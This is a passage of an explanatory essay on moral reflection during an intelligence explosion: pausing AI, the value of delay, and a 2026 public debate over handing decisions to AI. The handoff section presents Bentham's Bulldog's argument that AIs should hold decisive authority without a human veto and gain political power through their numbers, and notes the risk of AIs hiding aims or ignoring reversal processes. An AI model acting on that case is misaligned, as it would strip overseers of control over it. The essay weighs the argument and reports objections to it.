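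Pausing AI also slows the reflection that AI could do. In the illustration above, 100,000 AIs whose number never grew would need a billion years to complete 10^14 person-years. If the models stayed the same but the computing power for running them kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would need between 22 and 23 years, compared with seven when the models also improve. A pause would give people more time to understand each development, but much less AI thinking to draw on each year.

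The temporary ban on probes leaving the Solar System that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested would not have this drawback, because AI research could continue. Forethought suggests writing such a restriction into new laws or treaties, perhaps with an exception for verified scientific missions. Other limits on space resources could take effect once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill thinks a clause about travel beyond the Solar System might meet little resistance. Governments appear to think rapid space settlement is extremely unlikely in the next few decades, so they have little reason to object, but also little reason to negotiate seriously. A ban on leaving would not stop one country from seizing resources closer to home. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, enough for whoever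 captured it to outgrow every rival without fighting.

### How much a longer delay is worth

MacAskill's preference for short delays also reflects a view about how their value grows. In October 2025, in the exchange with Wei Dai, he considered an intelligence explosion driven by software improvements alone. He proposed that the value of stretching it out rises with the logarithm of its length, or levels off even faster. If *V* is the value and *T* the length, every doubling of *T* adds the same amount:

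$$V(2T) - V(T) = \log 2T - \log T = \log 2$$

Extending the explosion from six months to a year would therefore help as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. By the same rule, going from one year to a century would bring half the gain of going from one year to 10,000 years. MacAskill thought the gains probably grow even more slowly at long durations, because more time doesn't help with a problem people have completely solved. He also thought the first few months of delay would be especially useful, since they would keep people from being taken by surprise and give them a chance to arrange further delay.

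Dai replied that several problems might all need solving to reach a near-best future, and that this could make longer delays more valuable than a logarithm implies. One of Dai's formulas gives the chance of solving a single problem as

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1 + x/10}}$$

If *x* is in years, the chance of success starts at 50 per cent and rises to 75 per cent after ten years and 87.5 per cent after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if there are four such problems, all independent, and all four must be solved, the chance of success is *f* to the fourth power. It starts at about 6 per cent and rises to 32 per cent after ten years and 59 per cent after twenty. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first, and the gains shrink only after that.

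Dai gave two other reasons. During a long pause, people might find ways to enhance human intelligence, and each new cohort could speed up the work as it matured. Humanity might also come to understand enough to choose a good policy on AI, which would make the last stretch before that point enormously valuable. MacAskill's plan relies on a similar threshold, since he expects leaders who have reflected a little to see that they should go on. Even a one-month pause could be very valuable if that is long enough for leaders to reach this threshold, but it would achieve very little if they need twenty years.

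## Whether AI reflection could be trusted and acted on: the dispute up to late 2026

Under MacAskill's plans for gaining time, people decide at each renewal whether to keep reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should eventually stop making such decisions. In the June 2026 essay on handoff, AIs would both do the moral reflection and act on it, which MacAskill had called reckless in 2018.

### The case for handoff

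Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution shaped human character without regard to morality, while developers can aim directly at compassion and honesty, so AIs could in principle become far more virtuous than anyone alive. They could also find better answers to hard practical questions, such as how to divide up outer space so that rival settlers don't waste most of it competing. Some threats may also develop faster than any human can respond. On this view, keeping a human veto would make decisions worse, much as a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would make his chess worse.

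The essay's urgency comes mostly from guesses about value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the right view. The world people would drift into without handoff would, on the same guesses, have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world, or under 1 per cent of the best. If there is no right view, AIs would seek the compromise. For example, if half of humanity would become totalists after ideal reflection, totalists would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral theories, and the AIs would act on the parliament's decisions.

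Bentham's Bulldog would wait for six things before handing over most critical decisions:

- strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding aims of their own
- real aptitude for philosophy, including some moral views that people do not hold and a willingness to change them
- no interest in locking in whatever the AIs currently value
- preferences that stay stable unless there is a good reason to change them
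- immense cognitive superiority over humans
- a record of good lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the big decisions with AI advice

An early handoff should also be reversible through some legal process that lets humans take back control. That would help only if the AIs kept respecting the process once they ran the legal system, so it depends heavily on the first condition.

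The obvious objection to handoff is that it disenfranchises humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that almost all future minds will probably be digital, and that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise those minds instead. Humans could keep the solar system and a good share of other resources while AIs directed the rest. And democratic participation may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions, in which case better decision-makers would be an improvement. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that at least billions of beings would benefit for every human who lost a say.

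That estimate assumes that digital minds can have welfare and that AIs would protect it better than people would. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving AIs political rights and relying on their numbers to shift power to them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse had warned that giving every copy a vote would favour whichever AIs copied themselves fastest, which need not be the ones that reflect most carefully. Bentham's Bulldog would address this by regulating which AIs people may build, so humans would have to make some of the most important moral choices before handoff.

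### The public argument in November 2026

By autumn, people at AI companies were arguing about handoff in public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October lecture at Harvard against what he called a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people in the industry agree that this is inevitable, but not that it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large lab who held this view. He did not prefer permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and feared extinction more.

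Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that in February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had favoured letting AI decide in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society.

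Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished an AI that governs people from one that completes a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

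Amodei's distinction works well for driving, because people agree on what a safe journey is and can count the crashes. It works less well for moral reflection. An AI could complete the task "work out a fair way to divide the galaxies" from beginning to end. If people could not evaluate the answer and adopted it anyway, they would still hold formal power, but the AI would have made the decision.

In its written principles for its Claude models, Anthropic expresses an "eventual hope" that Claude will be good by the standards of a true, universal ethics, if one exists. If not, it hopes Claude will be good by the standards of a consensus that humanity's moral traditions might grow into, or failing that, by refined versions of Anthropic's own stated ideals. This is close to what Bentham's Bulldog, who quotes the principles with approval, wants AIs to aim for, but it does not give Claude authority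 over anyone. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would make AI advice easier to supervise, but they might rule out some of the fast reflection that could make a short delay enough.

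### Why Dai thinks people could not check the work

Wei Dai's objection applies to AI advisers as much as to AI rulers. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that humans are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI safely, or to supply the values it should follow. Dai expects that neither more time to think nor AIs that sincerely help people think will be enough, although talk of a long reflection suggests that people mainly need one or the other.

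Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and badly overestimate their ability. Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily lead them astray. Dai cites Objectivism and dialectical materialism, which convinced many intelligent people. People also use moral opinions partly to compete for status, but they rarely admit this because admitting it lowers their status. Worst of all, nobody understands what philosophy is well enough to know how to fix these faults.

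Dai had made a related point in January 2026, in a comment on MacAskill's viatopia essay. MacAskill wanted deliberation in which better arguments win over time. Dai replied that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better. Solving this, Dai argued, would take at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, and the result would have to convince everyone.

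This bears on Bentham's Bulldog's second condition. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing whether AIs are good at philosophy by surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks. But a good AI philosopher should hold some moral views that people reject. Such a view might be a discovery or a mistake, and the philosophers marking the test would have to tell which, using the same judgement that the AI was supposed to improve on. Another of the essay's safeguards is for governments to act only on plans that the leading models from several companies all endorse. This would make it harder for one company to slip in its own interests, but would do less about errors the models shared. One reader of Dai's post worried that society's thinking might come to depend on a few prolific AIs with similar habits of mind.

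Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects but thinks there is a decent chance that people will eventually build AIs able to solve it. He also argues that even an upgraded Claude would probably make better high-stakes decisions than current leaders. Dai could accept this and still object that an AI that is better than a president on familiar questions may go wrong on unfamiliar ones where nobody would notice.

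Dai's argument creates a problem for Dai's own proposal, because people who cannot judge philosophy may also be unable to judge whether they have corrected themselves. One reader asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, and suspected that the answer was never. Dai's main hope is that humans, who have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over a very long time, might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to derail it permanently. Dai's evidence includes the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which Dai treats as a case of people overrating their own philosophical and strategic competence, but another reader thought it looked like fraud and bad incentives.

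Dai sees some use for AI help. In the October 2025 exchange with MacAskill, a participant asked what Dai would do with a billion dollars of AI labour if a pause proved impossible. Dai answered that good strategic advice might then matter more than good philosophy. An AI good at strategy could tell people which questions to ask, and perhaps help leaders see which answers to trust. But different people might get different answers, and Dai wondered what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy.

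### What mathematics has that ethics lacks

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof appeared the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Mathematicians mainly have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. They do not have to trust the model that wrote the proof, or even follow its reasoning.

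A computer can check some parts of a moral argument in the same way. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain premises, or that several attractive principles contradict one another. In the earlier example of a trillion lives, it could verify the total under totalism and under a critical-level view with a threshold of 2. But it can't check whether the threshold should be 2 or 0, and the value of the galaxies depends on that. Similarly, a proof that five principles are inconsistent shows that people must give up at least one of them, but not which one.

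A reader of Dai's post made a similar point using the example of someone trying to factor a very large number. The person finds 2 and 7, then searches for a century and finds nothing more. If someone else suggests another factor, the person can quickly confirm it by dividing. A hypnotist could instead persuade the person that the number is 2 × 2, and that would also feel like learning something. The person could discover the error by multiplying the factors, but nobody knows of a similar test for ethics. Another reader replied that a number has the same factors however people look for them, whereas on some views of ethics there is no right answer beyond what careful reflection produces. If that is so, the hardest question is which changes of mind count as reflection rather than hypnosis.

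Some philosophers doubt that current AIs reason about morality at all. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) says that an AI has its own ethics only if it can work out which moral principles to follow, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu argues that current language models fail the first condition because they produce moral judgements by predicting text, without deriving the principles behind them. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it seems too quick. Language models also write proofs by predicting text, and they have found new ones, so how a model was trained does not settle what it can work out.

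Lu's comparison with board games is more useful. Observers attributed the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory to brute calculation using rules that humans supplied. They credited AlphaGo with something closer to insight, because it found new strategies in Go that professionals began to copy. Lu thinks an AI might deserve similar credit if its moral ideas were similarly original and taught people something. But Go players could see that AlphaGo's strange moves won games. A strange moral idea might spread just because it was flattering or persuasive, so its influence would be poor evidence that it was right.

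### What Ord and Dai think must come first

Dai offered the long self-correction as an alternative to the long reflection, but Ord replied that he endorsed both and saw them "as parts of the same thing", since people would have to remedy many of the flaws on Dai's list before they made irreversible choices. His version of the reflection would also include learning what is scientifically possible and what people would give up on each path. He said that he had not explicitly thought about many of the flaws Dai listed when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that his views had sharpened since.

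Ord and Dai still disagree about whether existential security should come before reflection. Ord thinks it should, as he did in 2020. Dai thinks humanity can become secure only once the self-correction is largely finished, because until then flawed people might drift into a mistaken set of values or end the process early out of overconfidence, and either could ruin the future as permanently as a war.

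Ord granted that Dai could be right about such traps, but he expected them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He would not set up a formal structure for the reflection, so he worried less that a bad start would doom it. Philosophy made great progress over the past three thousand years without such a structure, often with very few people free to take part. He thought humanity should succeed if people removed the traps and gave the process enough time, ideally thousands of years.

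Ord's optimism about slow traps is more reasonable for the kind of reflection he had in mind, which would come before superintelligence. When Dai asked about the timing, Ord said he thought MacAskill had pictured it that way too. Ord argued that humanity does not have to take the risk of building superintelligence, so in an ideally managed world it would develop narrower tools to help it think, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. People would delay radical steps, including superintelligence, until they knew the risk was low or unavoidable, or found a safer version. They could adopt other technologies in the meantime, and Ord complained that critics such as Hanson attack a blanket ban that neither he nor MacAskill proposed.

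MacAskill's own statements fit this less well. In 2018 he described a reflecting society with vastly more intelligence than ours and AI advisers that did moral philosophy, and his viatopia essay is explicitly about society after superintelligence. In Ord's version, an intelligence explosion would be one of the irreversible steps the reflection was supposed to delay. If it happened anyway, persuasive new ideas could spread within weeks, and people could no longer count on having centuries to notice a trap.

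### Why careful reflections could end in different places

Even AIs that reflected without obvious errors might disagree, because the result of reflection depends on where it starts and the order in which ideas are considered. A reader of Dai's post asked whether someone who set out to learn everything should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Each would affect how the person understood the others, and a perfect memory would not remove the problem. The reader also pointed out that moral intuitions come from familiar situations and become less reliable the further people extend them beyond those situations.

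Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People today may agree as much as they do because they have reflected so little. They also need many of the same things, such as health and wealth, whatever their ultimate aims. Once technology provides those in abundance, their aims may diverge, as in MacAskill's 2018 example of the two kinds of utilitarianism.

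A simple version of the model brings out what the disagreement depends on. If two people each take *n* independent random steps of equal length from the same point, the typical distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{2n}$$

After 100 steps they are about 14 steps apart, and after 10,000 they are about 141 apart, so more reflection means more disagreement. Now suppose something draws each person 1 per cent of the way back towards a common point before each step. The distance then levels off at about 10 steps, however long they continue, so even a weak pull greatly reduces disagreement over a long reflection.

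Moral truth might lead people to converge, if it exists and reflection tends towards it. If it does not exist, convergence would have to come from something people share, such as human nature. Forethought doubts that this would be enough. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Shared preferences give little guidance on this, since those experiences may be unlike anything a human has felt. Some of the remaining differences may not matter much, though. One reader in the thread with Dai thought that a good reflection should reject slavery and cults, but that its exact degree of libertarianism might be unimportant.

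### Whether people would act on the answer

Agreement would achieve little if people did not act on it. Forethought argues that moral truth, if it exists, would probably strike most people as alien. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may prefer not to learn claims that would require large sacrifices. If it does not, they may accept the conclusion without changing their behavior, as many people do when they agree that they should give more to charity.

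Leaders also choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and they could do the same with superintelligent advisers. Many people would not want to follow their wiser selves anyway. Someone buying a partner a birthday present might suspect that millions of years of reflection would reveal a better use for the money, and still buy the present. An AI could explain its reasons, but people might understand them no better than a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would understand an explanation of online privacy.

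Greater wealth might leave more for altruism, because people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy. Forethought finds only modest support for this. Billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They donate about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that.

Bentham's Bulldog shares this pessimism and sees it as a reason to hand decisions over to AIs. He argues that if AIs advised drastic action to help wild animals, most people would probably ignore them, so it would be better to let the AIs decide. But people who would reject the advice have the same reason to refuse AIs the power to act on it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already accept leaving the future to later generations who will disagree with them. The comparison is imperfect, because people raise the next generation and can't avoid being replaced by it, whereas they could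 choose not to hand power to AIs.

Forethought places more hope in trade between people who still disagree, which could lead to the kind of divided universe that MacAskill suggested in 2018. Most people could have the Milky Way, for instance, while a minority of total utilitarians used the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1 per cent of its potential to between 5 and 10 per cent.

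Trade works less well when several groups want as many galaxies as possible. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of those whose wants keep growing with resources. The others might want endless copies of themselves or ever more shrines. Threats could also destroy much of the gain from trade. Someone who cared nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an opponent who did care gave up resources. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats. Trade also needs many parties, because if only a few people hold power when the bargaining begins, perhaps none of them will hold the right moral view.
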